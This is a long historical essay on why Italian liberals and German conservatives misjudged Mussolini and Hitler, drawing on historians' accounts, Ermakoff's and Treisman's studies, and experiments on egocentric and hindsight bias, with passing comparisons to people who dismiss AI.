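The election of 1919, the first under proportional representation, broke the liberals' hold on parliament. The Socialists won 156 of the 508 seats and the new Catholic party, the Popolari, won 100, which together gave them just over half (Forcellese, 2024). Adinolfi (2025) argues in *The Rise of Mass Parties, Liberal Italy, and the Fascist Dawn (1919–1924)* that the conservatives never built a mass party to compete with them. Many liberals joined with anyone who opposed the Socialists. Forcellese notes that historians often treat the joint lists in the local elections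 of 1920 as a trial run for the 1921 general election and as a great opportunity for the small Fascist groups.

In the spring of 1921 Giolitti dissolved the Chamber of Deputies, hoping to profit from the Communists' split from the Socialists in January. According to MuseoTorino, he favoured "national blocs" throughout the country to weaken both the Socialists and the Popolari. Museo virtuale Matteotti's *1921* notes that his inclusion of the Fascists was consistent with the policy he had already tried on Socialists and Catholics.

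When the Fascists stood alone in 1919, Mussolini's list in Milan won fewer than 5,000 votes and no seats. Judged by elections, they looked like a minor group that needed Giolitti much more than he needed them. But their growth since then had been mainly in the squads, armed bands in black shirts that attacked Socialist offices, newspapers and farm workers' unions, often with money from landowners.

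On 15 May 1921 the National Bloc won 19.1 per cent of the vote and 105 of 535 seats, 35 of them held by Fascists, according to MDWiki's *National Bloc (Italy, 1921)*. The Socialists fell to 122 seats, but the Communists took 16 and the Popolari rose to 107 (*1921 in Italy*). Together, the three parties Giolitti had hoped to shrink still held about 46 per cent of the Chamber, down from about 50. To achieve this small gain, Giolitti had given Mussolini a seat in parliament and the standing of a government ally.

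Mussolini broke with Giolitti almost at once. Within days of the vote he told a newspaper that Fascism leaned towards a republic, and his deputies took seats on the far right and refused to join Giolitti's majority. In June he used an early speech to attack the address that Giolitti's government had written for the king. He disputed its claim that Italy now held the whole Alpine barrier, and said that Fascists felt lively sympathy for a nationalist movement in the Swiss canton of Ticino (text reproduced in Fondazione Feltrinelli, 2021). This was a shrewd choice of subject because it let him appear more patriotic than the government, when patriotism was supposed to make him its ally. On 26 June Giolitti defended his record in the Chamber and won a vote of confidence, but the margin was too narrow to govern with, so he resigned and never held office again.

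### The fireworks remark

Giolitti is supposed to have said that the Fascist candidates would be like fireworks, which make a lot of noise and leave only smoke. Accounts of Italy use this remark much as accounts of Germany use Papen's boast about pushing Hitler into a corner, but the origin of Giolitti's remark is much less clear. In English-language histories, he usually says it to the British ambassador in Rome. If so, the first record should be a dispatch to London from the spring of 1921. Until someone can point to that dispatch, the remark is plausible hearsay, like "We've hired him".

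His recorded speeches are better evidence, and they give a somewhat different picture. On 26 June 1921 he answered Turati, who had warned him against holding elections amid so much violence. Giolitti said he was deeply convinced that there had been no better way to calm the country. As proof, he cited the speeches in which Mussolini and Turati had both told the new Chamber that the violence must end. If Giolitti had expected the Fascists to vanish in smoke, he would not have needed Mussolini's help to pacify the country. He seems to have thought that they would last and settle down.

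### What ministers made of the violence

In *Il realismo impossibile*, Cerasi (2022) examined why experienced politicians failed to see what the squads were doing to the state. She read a large but unsystematic sample of the questions that deputies put to ministers between 1919 and 1922, and compared the Socialists' reports of attacks with the government's replies.

During Giolitti's last government the replies mostly came from Camillo Corradini, his deputy at the interior ministry. In July 1920 a crowd wrecked the printing works of the Rome edition of *Avanti!*, the Socialist newspaper. Corradini was embarrassed and suspended the local police official. His tone changed in the autumn, when the Socialists won control of many town councils. After Fascists, helped by police, attacked the town hall at Roccasecca because it was flying a red flag, he quoted the prefect's opinion that the people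 who had elected the council were not really Socialists. In December a Socialist deputy, Giuseppe Modigliani, asked about an armed raid on striking peasants near Florence and argued that Fascists were coordinating such raids across Italy. Corradini denied that the government tolerated the raids and read out the orders he had sent to stop them, but said Italy had too few police to carry out the orders.

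On 2 February 1921 Giolitti described the violence as part of a struggle between labour and capital that had been going on for thirty years. He said he had not used force against the Sicilian peasant leagues in the 1890s or against the workers who occupied the factories, and that he would proceed in the same way now, by restoring the rule of law. In June he repeated the comparison with the factory occupations.

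The comparison was poor because the workers in the factories wanted things that an employer could grant, and they went home once they had some of them. The squads wanted to destroy the Socialist unions and councils, and they said so. When Fascist deputies assaulted the Communist Francesco Misiano on the opening day of the new Chamber, their colleague Valentino Coda took responsibility for the whole group and said that they had served a "higher legality". Evidence of Fascist aims was therefore on the parliamentary record two weeks before Giolitti's speech about pacification.

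Cerasi concludes that among army officers, the police and right-wing liberals, the problem was "political culture" rather than misunderstanding or temporary blindness. They shared the squads' wartime patriotism and believed that the trade unions were the real threat to the state. She finds that Giolitti, who had opposed Italy's entry into the war, had no such sympathy but calculated that the squads would weaken the Socialists and give him a Chamber he could manage. She also thinks that he and his predecessor, Francesco Saverio Nitti, considered the disorder less important than peace treaties and public finance.

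If this is right, many liberals' attitude to the Fascists came more from sharing an enemy than from underrating them. That would weaken the comparison with people who dismiss AI, because part of what looks like misjudgement would be preference. But Cerasi's evidence consists of public replies, and a minister will usually defend his police whatever he privately thinks. The replies are better evidence of the government's habits than of Giolitti's opinion of Mussolini.

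Some of the liberals' information was also bad. Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy, gave an example in a speech included in a collection from Einaudi (2024). According to Matteotti, the authorities' own reports said that somebody in Ferrara had fired revolvers at a group of bakers who were walking along singing, and had wounded one of them. The *Giornale d'Italia*, a moderate liberal newspaper that wanted a conservative front with Fascist support, instead reported that unknown people had attacked some Fascists and that a shot had hit a passer-by.

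### People who saw further

Matteotti came from the Polesine, a farming district in the Po delta where the Fascist squads were especially active. On 31 January 1921 he told the Chamber that Italy had an organisation of armed gangs, with known leaders and headquarters, that openly announced its reprisals and then carried them out. In March a band of Fascists seized him, beat him, drove him around the countryside threatening to kill him, and warned him never to return to his constituency. He had seen for himself the violence that ministers in Rome knew about from prefects' telegrams, which probably explains his foresight better than his being a Socialist does. His party met at Livorno in January 1921 and, according to the Museo virtuale Matteotti, argued about Moscow and said nothing about Fascism.

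Antonio Gramsci, who would soon co-found the Communist Party, wrote in the spring of 1920 that either the workers would take power or a tremendous reaction would follow. Oxford University Press's *Mussolini and the March on Rome* counts him among the few who saw that Mussolini was moving towards dictatorship. Adinolfi, however, holds that none of the actors could at first have foreseen how events would end. The two views are compatible, because recognising an organised attack on the labour movement and on free institutions, as Matteotti and Gramsci did, is very different from predicting that the king would make Mussolini prime minister.

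Liberals had less evidence about Mussolini's own skill, and some of it was misleading. In August 1921 he signed a "pacification pact" with the Socialists. The squad leaders of the Po valley rebelled, covered Bologna with posters calling him a traitor, and forced him to back down. He did so in time to keep the leadership, and by November he had turned the unruly movement into a party with himself at its head. But a liberal could easily have taken the revolt to mean that Mussolini was the reasonable Fascist, too weak to control his own men, and that office would strengthen him against them.

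### October 1922

Luigi Facta, a loyal follower of Giolitti's, became prime minister in February 1922. He was so weak that everyone expected another government soon, and the former prime ministers all had hopes of leading it. Mussolini, directly or through go-betweens, kept in touch with most of them:

- With Giolitti, he worked through Alfredo Lusignoli, the prefect of Milan, who carried terms for a coalition to the old man's home in Piedmont.
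- With Nitti, whom Giolitti's followers detested, Fascist go-betweens had been in contact since the summer. A meeting of Nitti, D'Annunzio and Mussolini fell through in August when D'Annunzio was badly hurt in a fall from a window.
- He called on Antonio Salandra, the conservative who had taken Italy into the war in 1915, on his way to a Fascist rally in Naples in late October. Salandra came away expecting Fascist ministers in the next cabinet, perhaps his own.
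- Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, prime minister at the end of the war, also heard encouraging hints, and Facta's friends hoped that the Fascists might simply join his government.

Each offer was believable, because Mussolini had only 35 deputies and a share in a coalition was the most that such a party could normally expect. The politicians were rivals, so they were unlikely to discuss the offers with one another. As in Germany, an outsider gained from insiders' quarrels. The man Mussolini feared was Giolitti. Mussolini's press chief, Cesare Rossi, who later broke with him, recalled him saying that the Fascists were finished if Giolitti returned to power, since Giolitti had not hesitated to shell D'Annunzio at Fiume. So Mussolini had drawn the lesson from Fiume that Giolitti had missed, and while Giolitti waited in Piedmont for an agreement, he was not in Rome giving orders to the army.

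After the Naples rally ended peacefully, Facta telegraphed King Victor Emmanuel III that he thought the plan for a march on Rome was dead. Three days later Fascist squads began to seize prefectures, telegraph offices and railway stations across northern and central Italy. Facta's cabinet decided to declare martial law. On the morning of 28 October the king refused to sign the decree, and then asked Salandra to form a government that included Mussolini.

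Several leading Fascists in Rome favoured this, but Mussolini, who had stayed in Milan, refused. He wrote in his newspaper that the government must be clearly Fascist, and he would not take the train to Rome until he had the king's invitation in writing. Salandra gave up, and on 30 October the king appointed Mussolini. The marchers were poorly armed and standing in the rain, and the army could probably have scattered them. Mussolini succeeded from a weak position by judging that his opponents would rather compromise than fight, and then demanding more when they offered to compromise.

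### When the liberals changed their minds

The new cabinet included liberals, Popolari and military men as well as Fascists, and most liberals found it reassuring. Mussolini told the Chamber in November that he could have turned it into a camp for his soldiers, but Giolitti, Orlando and Salandra still voted for him. Gaetano Mosca, a political scientist who sat in the Senate, praised the Fascists for defeating the threat of a proletarian dictatorship and hoped they would now restore representative government. According to Cerasi, he still saw the unions as the main danger weeks after the march.

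In 1923 Giacomo Acerbo, Mussolini's undersecretary, drafted an electoral law that gave two-thirds of the seats to the list with the most votes, provided it won a quarter of the total. Giolitti chaired the committee that examined the bill, and Orlando and Salandra sat on it. All three supported the law, partly because they blamed proportional representation for weak governments. Armed blackshirts watched from the galleries while the Chamber passed it. At the election of April 1924 Orlando and Salandra stood on Mussolini's list. Liberal prime ministers had long absorbed their opponents into their majorities, a practice called trasformismo, and now a Fascist prime minister was absorbing liberals. Giolitti ran a separate list, which won 58,681 votes in Piedmont against 265,823 for Mussolini's, according to MuseoTorino.

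On 30 May Matteotti asked the new Chamber to annul the election, arguing that the government itself had declared that it did not feel bound by the result. ANPI Reggio Emilia's *Giacomo Matteotti il testo dell'ultimo celebre discorso* (2026) reprints the speech. On 10 June Fascists kidnapped and murdered Matteotti.

Even this did not turn everybody against Mussolini. Benedetto Croce, the most famous philosopher in Italy and a minister in Giolitti's last cabinet, voted confidence in him in the Senate two weeks later. Croce thought that Fascism had done some good and should have time to become more normal. He became an open opponent only in 1925, and on 1 May that year he published a manifesto against the regime that many leading intellectuals signed. Giolitti and Orlando went into opposition in November 1924, when Time reported that Salandra was still voting for the government. Giolitti objected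 mainly to the muzzling of the press. Luigi Albertini, the editor of the *Corriere della Sera*, had justified Fascism in August 1922 as a reaction to Socialist disorder, but he and Mosca both turned firmly against Mussolini during 1924. Albertini told the Senate that Salandra ought to have followed Giolitti and Orlando. Salandra went into opposition around the turn of the year.

One senator in these debates said that the broad cabinet of 1922 had given good reason for hope, and that Mussolini had since disowned the liberals' principles (Italian Senate). He was blaming Mussolini's later conduct rather than the liberals' original judgement, but by then the explanation made little difference. On 3 January 1925 Mussolini dared the Chamber to impeach him, and Time's *Flaming Oratory* describes a moment of "dreadful silence" followed by Fascist cheering.

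### How this differed from Germany

Papen and Hugenberg relied mainly on rank and office to control Hitler, and Salandra hoped to do much the same with Mussolini in October 1922. Giolitti had a more respectable argument, because he had used a method on Socialists and Catholics for decades and it had generally worked. He could misjudge Mussolini without thinking him a fool, by assuming he was the same kind of opponent as they were.

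Giolitti's earlier opponents had wanted things that parliament could give them, and he had controlled the prefects and the police when he bargained with them. The Fascists, however, could get what they wanted by force, often with help from state officials. Early in 1922 Italo Balbo, the Fascist leader in Ferrara, boasted, "The prefect does what I tell him."

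## What historians and comparative studies say went wrong

Papen's opinion of Hitler hardly matters if Hitler or somebody like him was bound to take power in Germany. *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, Beck and Jones's introduction to a book of essays on 1932 to 1934, describes several historians who came close to this view. George Mosse thought nationalist and anti-liberal ideas had such a hold on German culture that something like Hitlerism would most likely have won even without the Depression. Fritz Fischer argued that the elites of 1914 formed the same alliance again around 1930 and turned to Hitler for help against democracy.

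Karl Dietrich Bracher also emphasised long-term causes, but he thought they made individual decisions more important. Conflicts between economic interests had paralysed parliament since the autumn of 1929, so the decisions of a few people around Hindenburg mattered far more than they would have in normal times. Heinrich August Winkler added that these people had other options in the last months of the republic, above all because the Nazis had just lost votes and their chief organiser. Beck and Jones agree that Hitler's appointment was avoidable.

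One explanation, used in the comparison with people who dismiss AI, is that the conservatives chose as they did because they didn't see how able Hitler was. Historians have offered several others, some of which would hold even if Papen had recognized his ability.

### Quarrels and blunders

Henry Ashby Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) follows the events of January 1933 almost day by day and attributes Hitler's appointment mostly to personal blunders. According to Beck and Jones, Turner thought the Nazi party was on the verge of collapse until Hitler met Papen on 4 January, and that even then Schleicher and his colleagues in the defence ministry could have stopped Hitler if they had resolved to act. Turner gave much weight to hurt feelings, especially Papen's grudge against Schleicher.

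This account fits badly with the idea that people underrated Hitler's skill. If quarrelling rivals rescued a failing party, people were reasonable to doubt its prospects, and the conservatives' mistake was to rescue it. But Turner probably overstates Hitler's luck. Gregor Strasser and others in the party would have settled for less than the chancellorship in 1932. Hitler could not have planned the quarrel, but because he held out, he was still available as chancellor when Papen went looking for an ally against Schleicher.

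In a chapter of the same volume, Larry Eugene Jones reinterprets Schleicher's blunder. Schleicher planned to tame the Nazis by bringing them into government. He expected this to make them more moderate, as it had the once-revolutionary Social Democrats, and to deprive them of the advantages of opposition. Jones doubts the common view that Schleicher wanted to split the Nazi Party in December 1932. He thinks Schleicher hoped to strengthen its moderates and bring the party into the government, and never accepted Hitler as chancellor.

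Of his rivals, Schleicher most clearly underrated Papen, whom he had picked for chancellor as a man he could direct. Reportedly, when someone objected that Papen had no head, Schleicher replied that he didn't need one, because he was a hat. Seven months later Papen was negotiating with Hitler behind Schleicher's back.

### Shared aims

Hans Mommsen objected that Bracher's focus on Hitler in effect excused everyone else. A similar objection applies to stories about underrating. A former minister who says that Hitler's political genius fooled him admits to being foolish, which is much less damaging than admitting that he agreed with Hitler. Most people who left memoirs of January 1933 wrote them after 1945, when they had strong reason to say that they had been fooled.

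There is good evidence that the conservatives agreed with much of what Hitler wanted. They too hoped to end parliamentary government, crush the left and rearm. In a chapter of the Beck and Jones volume, Peter Hayes shows that Hitler's appointment caught most business leaders off guard, but that they soon gave massive sums to the Nazi campaign for the March elections. They later removed Jews from their boards, in some cases very reluctantly. Hermann Beck examines the violence of early 1933 against the roughly 80,000 East European Jews living in Germany, which included kidnapping, robbery and murder. Officials who knew about the attacks played them down, and often invented offences by the victims to explain them. These people could help Hitler without misjudging his ability.

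Beck's earlier book, *The Fateful Alliance* (2008), complicates this picture by showing that the Nazis attacked conservatives too. In the spring of 1933 they beat and threatened members of Hugenberg's party, whose leaders stayed in the alliance anyway. Shared aims explain why the conservatives wanted Hitler's voters on their side, but not why men who had tried to keep the police out of his hands ended up with no party, no offices and, in some cases, dead colleagues. They miscalculated, and sympathy may have made them careless, since a person who likes half of a programme tends to worry less about the other half.

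Wolfram Pyta argues in his 2007 biography of Hindenburg that the president, the most important man in the affair, made no mistake by his own standards. In Pyta's account, Hindenburg guarded his reputation, wanted to be remembered for uniting the nation, and appointed Hitler because he believed a government of the whole nationalist right would unite it. Pyta rejects the view that Hindenburg was a confused old man controlled by his advisers. In his political testament of 1934, Hindenburg praised Hitler for leading Germans towards unity across class lines.

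The strongest objection to Pyta is that Hindenburg held out against Hitler for half a year, which he would hardly have done if he had fully wanted the result. But he may have wanted Hitler's movement in the government, feared Hitler's promises, and changed his mind about the danger once the new chancellor treated him with great respect. In that case, his satisfaction in 1934 is weak evidence of his judgement in January 1933.

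### Parties without voters

In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt traces German conservatives' need for Hitler to their weak party organisation decades earlier. Britain's Conservatives built a strong national organisation before most men could vote and learned to win elections, so they could live with democracy. German conservatives relied instead on friendly officials, unequal voting rules and farmers' leagues. When those supports weakened, they had no party organisation that could attract new voters or keep radicals out.

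Hugenberg's party fits this account. It won 20.5 per cent of the vote in December 1924 and 14.2 per cent in 1928. Hugenberg then took over from a more moderate leader with the help of angry local branches and his own newspapers, and in 1930 the party won only 7 per cent. By 1932 conservatives held the presidency, the army and the ministries, but few people voted for them.

This explains why they were looking for a partner, but not why they accepted Hitler's terms. Their weakness was also a reason to be more careful, because their ministers could not turn to the voters if the partner broke his word. They knew they had few votes, but they wrongly thought that holding office would make up for it. Jones (2005), in *Franz von Papen, the German Center Party, and the Failure of Catholic Conservatism*, notes that Papen's presence in the cabinet calmed many Germans who would otherwise have feared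 Hitler. Papen therefore had something Hitler needed, but Hitler got the benefit of it on the day the cabinet took office, and Papen couldn't easily take it back.

### How groups talk themselves into surrender

The Enabling Act of March 1933 raises the same questions more sharply, because elected politicians voted for it. The act needed a two-thirds majority. Even with the Communists shut out, Hitler was 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, and the Catholic Centre party supplied the missing votes. Seven years later, after the German army had defeated France, the French parliament met in Vichy and voted 570 to 80 to give full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, which ended the Third Republic.

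Ermakoff (2008), in *Ruling Oneself Out*, calls these two votes collective abdications, meaning decisions by a group to give up its power and declare the surrender legitimate. He finds each of the usual explanations (coercion, miscalculation and ideology) incomplete or misleading.

Evrigenis (2009), in a review of *Ruling Oneself Out*, considers coercion the most compelling of the usual explanations, but points out that fear makes groups resist just as often as it makes them submit. Nazi storm troopers crowded the opera house where the Reichstag met, and many Social Democratic deputies were already in custody. The Social Democrats who could attend faced worse threats than the Centre, yet all of them voted no. Ermakoff tests the coercion explanation statistically for France, comparing how 670 parliamentarians acted with whether the Germans had occupied their constituencies, and controlling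 for their political camp and whether they sat in the Chamber or the Senate.

The explanation closest to underrating is miscalculation, the view that the Centre believed Hitler's assurances. In his speech he promised to use the new powers only in emergencies, and Ludwig Kaas, the party's leader, had asked him to confirm his other promises in a letter, which never came. But the Centre's deputies had watched Hitler govern for two months, and at their meeting on 23 March the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning told them that nobody had ever demanded anything so monstrous of a parliament. It is hard to say that the whole group misjudged Hitler when some of its best-known members judged him correctly and said so.

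Ideology alone doesn't explain the votes any better. According to Martin Menke's chapter in the Beck and Jones volume, Kaas thought that all patriotic forces should unite, but he also feared Nazi violence. Most Centre deputies were not Nazis in any sense. In France, voters had given the same Chamber a left-wing majority in 1936, yet most of the Socialists who took part in the vote supported Pétain.

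Ermakoff's own explanation begins with a deputy who would like to resist, but only if others do too. Voting no with forty colleagues would be a stand, while voting no alone would change nothing and identify him to the storm troopers. His decision therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and their decisions depend on what they expect of him. In ordinary times he could guess from their past votes, but in a crisis those votes are a poor guide, so he looks for other signs.

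An invented example shows how much deputies' expectations of each other can matter. Suppose that 40 of a party's 70 deputies would vote no if they expected at least 30 others to join them. If each of the 40 expects that, they all vote no and the leadership faces a revolt. If each expects only 10 others, all 40 vote yes, even though nobody's opinion of the bill or its author is different.

The book distinguishes three ways people form these expectations. In sequential alignment, they act one after another, and those who decide later follow the count so far. With local knowledge, they talk to a few colleagues and assume the rest of the group thinks the same. In tacit coordination, they all look to a prominent person or a public statement because each expects everyone else to do so. This makes leaders' silence dangerous, since people tend to interpret it as consent. On 23 March, Kaas spoke for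 the act. About a dozen deputies, including Brüning, opposed it in a trial vote but then agreed to vote with the majority, and the Centre voted yes as a block in the Reichstag.

*Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010), a critical article on the book, says the theory can hold for any group that faces possible persecution and has to decide whether to resist or give in. Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), reports that the sociologist Ari Adut pointed to opportunism and the retaliation French deputies expected in July 1940 as motives.

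Wieviorka's *Orphans of the Republic*, a study of the same French vote, poses a more serious challenge. It rejects the legend that ignorant or frightened deputies voted without thinking, and finds that most of them made a considered decision for Pétain. If they really wanted him, alignment explains little of the vote. The two accounts are compatible only if the deputies also considered how everybody else was about to vote. Some evidence suggests that they did. A VoxEU column reports that members of political families whose founder had defended democracy were 9.6 to 15.1 percentage points more likely than other parliamentarians to oppose the transfer of power. It concludes that democracies need representatives who don't follow the herd.

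Ermakoff's theory applies less directly to January 1933, because nobody was threatening Papen or Hugenberg then. But the four conservatives in Quaatz's diary had the same difficulty on a small scale. All of them privately opposed the appointment, and none would risk stopping it. A group can give way like this even if every member judges the leader accurately.

### Counting rulers' mistakes

Two votes and two appointments are only a few cases. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined far more, but of the opposite change. He asked how undemocratic governments since 1800 had become more democratic, and in particular whether their rulers had intended this.

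Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions from existing datasets, which together produced 316 episodes. He dropped 46 in which he could find no actual reform. His *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) gives the example of Chile in 1909, which crossed one dataset's threshold only because more men had learned to read and so qualified to vote. He summarized the events of each of the remaining 270 episodes from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables, more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated how well the evidence fitted each explanation on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

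Treisman defines a mistake as choosing a course that, given the real probabilities, served the ruler worse than another he could have taken. He identifies ten types, including failing to compromise in time, calling an election and losing it, alienating the army, and promoting a secret reformer. He counts an episode as democratization by mistake if at least one of these probably or very probably happened and contributed to the outcome.

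On average, 74 per cent of the episodes met this test, with a range of 67 to 85 per cent depending on the definition of democratization. Rulers deliberately chose democracy in an average of 23 per cent and lost power without any clear mistake in the remaining 3 per cent. Half of all episodes contained two or more mistakes, so in many cases a reader could reject one mistake without changing the result. A research assistant also classified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing Treisman's answers. Treisman and the assistant each attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes.

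The most common mistake was alienating the army or security services, which occurred in 26 per cent of episodes on average. Mishandled elections and repression that backfired each occurred in 22 per cent. Failure to make a timely concession occurred in 13 per cent, and handing power to somebody who turned out to be a reformer, or too weak to resist reform, in 8 per cent.

Treisman did not count underrated opponents separately, but they appear in many of his examples. Louis-Philippe of France refused even mild reforms in 1848 and lost his throne. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina misjudged Britain's will to fight, invading the Falkland Islands in 1982 after judging a British military response "scarcely possible". Francisco Franco made a different error. He noticed the "dangerous" ambition of a young official called Adolfo Suárez but let him rise anyway, and seems to have missed what he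 might do with it. Suárez later dismantled the dictatorship. Rulers who lost elections they had called, such as Augusto Pinochet in Chile, had mainly overrated themselves. In the working-paper version of *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2017) connected the mistakes with overconfidence and the illusion of control.

Treisman's 74 per cent rests on a definition that includes rulers who reasoned well from bad information, while underrating, as defined at the start, means ignoring available evidence. He also studied only episodes that ended in democratization, and says this limits what can be learned from them about why leaders make mistakes. Other rulers may have made the same mistakes and kept power. Hindsight also makes it easy to see what a deposed ruler should have done. Treisman tried to guard against this by counting a mistake only if the ruler had a feasible alternative, and he excluded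 the roughly 7 per cent of supposed mistakes that the ruler could have avoided only if much earlier history had also been different.

He thinks errors also cause democracies to fail, and he lists appointing a regime's opponents as one of them. The cases of Papen and Giolitti fit this description, but he doesn't count how often this has happened.

### Dismissed leaders who failed

Hitler's skill may also look greater than it was because he won. Had his party broken up in February 1933, historians would probably describe his refusal of the vice-chancellorship as a mistake made out of vanity. Other leaders whom established politicians ridiculed did fail. General Georges Boulanger was the most popular man in France in the late 1880s. Charles Floquet, the prime minister, told him in the Chamber that at his age Napoleon was dead. Royalists financed Boulanger in the hope of using him to restore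 the monarchy, much as Papen hoped to use Hitler. When he won a by-election in Paris in January 1889, his followers urged him to seize power, but he did nothing. He fled to Brussels when the government moved against him, and shot himself on his mistress's grave in 1891. In Britain, Sir Oswald Mosley, a former minister and a brilliant speaker, founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932. P. G. Wodehouse parodied him as a comic character, and his party never won a seat in parliament.

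The cases of Hitler and Mussolini show that experienced politicians can dismiss a capable opponent and suffer for it, and they show in detail how such politicians reason. They don't show how often such dismissals are wrong. Measuring that would require a list of the outsiders whom insiders dismissed at the time, including the many who are now forgotten, and a count of how many proved the insiders wrong. No such list seems to exist. If it had a hundred names and five of them had succeeded, the insiders would have been right 95 times. Dismissal might still have been a bad basis for policy, because the five could do more harm than the other 95 combined.

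Even a handover of power does not always end in dictatorship. A Politika article on renunciations of power compares the vote for Pétain with the vote of 2 June 1958, when the French parliament gave General Charles de Gaulle a mandate to write a new constitution. The 1958 vote ended the Fourth Republic, but France remained a democracy.

### Ability, aims or leverage

Scholars most often fault the elites for misjudging their own leverage. Mommsen held that the conservatives let others dupe them into believing they could control Hitler. Ritthaler said much the same about Hindenburg, and Jones describes Papen as unable to contain the movement he had helped into office. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Ziblatt and Steven Levitsky give two main reasons why established politicians hand power to would-be autocrats: the politicians believe they can control them, or the two sides' programmes overlap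 enough to make the surrender attractive. The most common mistake that Treisman identifies points the same way, since a ruler who loses his army has probably misjudged his hold over it. Pyta is the main dissenter. In his account, Hindenburg got what he wanted and so made no such error.

The second mistake was misjudging the leaders' aims. This mattered more in Italy, where Giolitti expected the Fascists to settle down once they had a share of power. The German conservatives had less excuse, since Hitler had told Hindenburg his aims outright.

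Few of these historians argue that the elites simply thought Hitler or Mussolini incapable. Their narrower criticism is that Papen and his colleagues knew Hitler could move a crowd and hold out for what he wanted, but did not expect him to be good at governing alongside them. So they overlooked the skill that mattered most to their plan, his ability to win over, one at a time, the president, the generals and the ministers who were supposed to restrain him.

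## Experiments on how people misjudge rivals and machines

Papen and his colleagues knew a lot about Hitler but made little use of it when they estimated their own chances. Psychologists have found a similar failure in students playing a trivia game.

### Judging a rival

Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, ran six experiments on how people judge their chances of winning. In one, 50 students at the University of Iowa met in pairs, chatted for five minutes and learned they would play a trivia game against each other. Each student then estimated their chance of winning in each of 30 categories, half of them easy (such as fast food chains) and half hard (such as Baroque music). Each category has one winner, so the average estimate should be 50 per cent for both easy and hard categories. Students who answered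 in percentages gave themselves 63 per cent on the easy categories and 19 per cent on the hard ones. All 50 students were more optimistic about the easy categories.

A further experiment, with 160 students, showed where this bias comes from. The students rated their own and their opponent's knowledge of each category on a seven-point scale. The ratings were nearly equal, averaging 4.9 and 5.0 for the easy categories, so the students knew that an easy category would be easy for the opponent too. But the half who estimated their own chance of winning relied almost entirely on how much they themselves knew, and their estimates for easy and hard categories differed by 30 points. The other half estimated the *opponent's* chance, and the gap was only 9 points. The wording of the question therefore accounts for part of the bias, and a habit of thinking about oneself first seems to account for the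 rest.

Even an obvious reminder that everybody is in the same position doesn't remove the tendency to overlook how shared conditions affect rivals. Of 89 students in another experiment, 70 thought that a graduate-level exam would hurt their chances of finishing in the top half of the class, and 2 thought it would help. In a poker experiment with 97 students, players bet 23 to 29 per cent more chips when some cards were wild, although their opponents were just as likely to get the wild cards. They bet more even before they looked at their cards.

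This bias differs from underrating a rival, since on the hard categories the students overrated their opponents, giving them a 57 per cent chance. It produces overconfidence when something makes the contest easier for everyone, and a seat in the cabinet of January 1933 was arguably such a benefit. Papen thought about what he could do with his access to Hindenburg, but Hitler had access too. The experiments can't show that Papen reasoned this way, but they make it a plausible mistake for someone with a fairly accurate opinion of Hitler.

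The economists Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, looked for the same neglect of competitors in business decisions. Each player had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, and the others lost their $10. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and puzzles or a quiz decided it in others. More players entered when skill decided. Entry was highest in the sessions whose volunteers had signed up knowing that skill would count, apparently because they forgot that everyone else there had done the same. Players' forecasts of how many others would enter indicated that they were mostly overconfident about their own skill, rather than unaware of how crowded the market would be.

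This result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill contests attracted too many entrants. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse on the sports and current events quiz and sensibly stayed out. A second experiment, in which players added up numbers, showed no effect of overconfidence. The trivia and poker results are more robust, but they come from students at two American universities.

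People also judge ability by manner, as upper-class Germans did with Hitler. In *Evidence for the reproduction of social class in brief speech* (2019), Kraus and colleagues found that listeners could guess a speaker's social class better than chance from a few words. People with hiring experience also judged higher-class job applicants to be more competent based on a short conversation before the interview. An accent might matter in a few jobs but is a poor guide to most skills.

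### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who reads about Papen already knows what Hitler did next, which can lead to hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff began the study of this bias in 1975 with an experiment about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which his students knew nothing about. According to the essay *Hindsight bias*, five groups read the same account of the war. Fischhoff told four of the groups different endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He told the fifth group no ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, and people tended to rate the ending they had heard as more probable than the uninformed group did.

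Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and afterwards asked them to recall their predictions. Participants who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao remembered having thought it likely, according to *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016).

Later researchers have had mixed results with the Gurkha design. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found the bias in a sample of 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025) found no difference between informed and uninformed judgements among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12 standard deviations) when they pooled all the comparisons. Chen's team also repeated a related experiment on how 608 people judged the results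 of scientific studies. FORRT reports a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations for that experiment. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its effect in the experiment that made it famous may be much smaller than its reputation suggests.

The distortion of memory matters more for the 1930s than the Gurkha result does. A politician who wrote in 1950 that he had always feared Hitler may have sincerely misremembered, which is another reason to prefer Quaatz's diary to the memoirs. Written history can also pass the bias on to readers. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have documented it in Wikipedia articles. Histories of January 1933 tend to omit the many events that did not lead to Hitler's appointment, so the warnings look more numerous than they did to Hugenberg.

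The bias also affects what people expect of themselves. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) suggests that people who underestimate how much they had to learn could end up with "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Someone who finds Papen's mistake obvious will probably expect to notice a similar mistake today, whether his own or that of people he disagrees with about AI.

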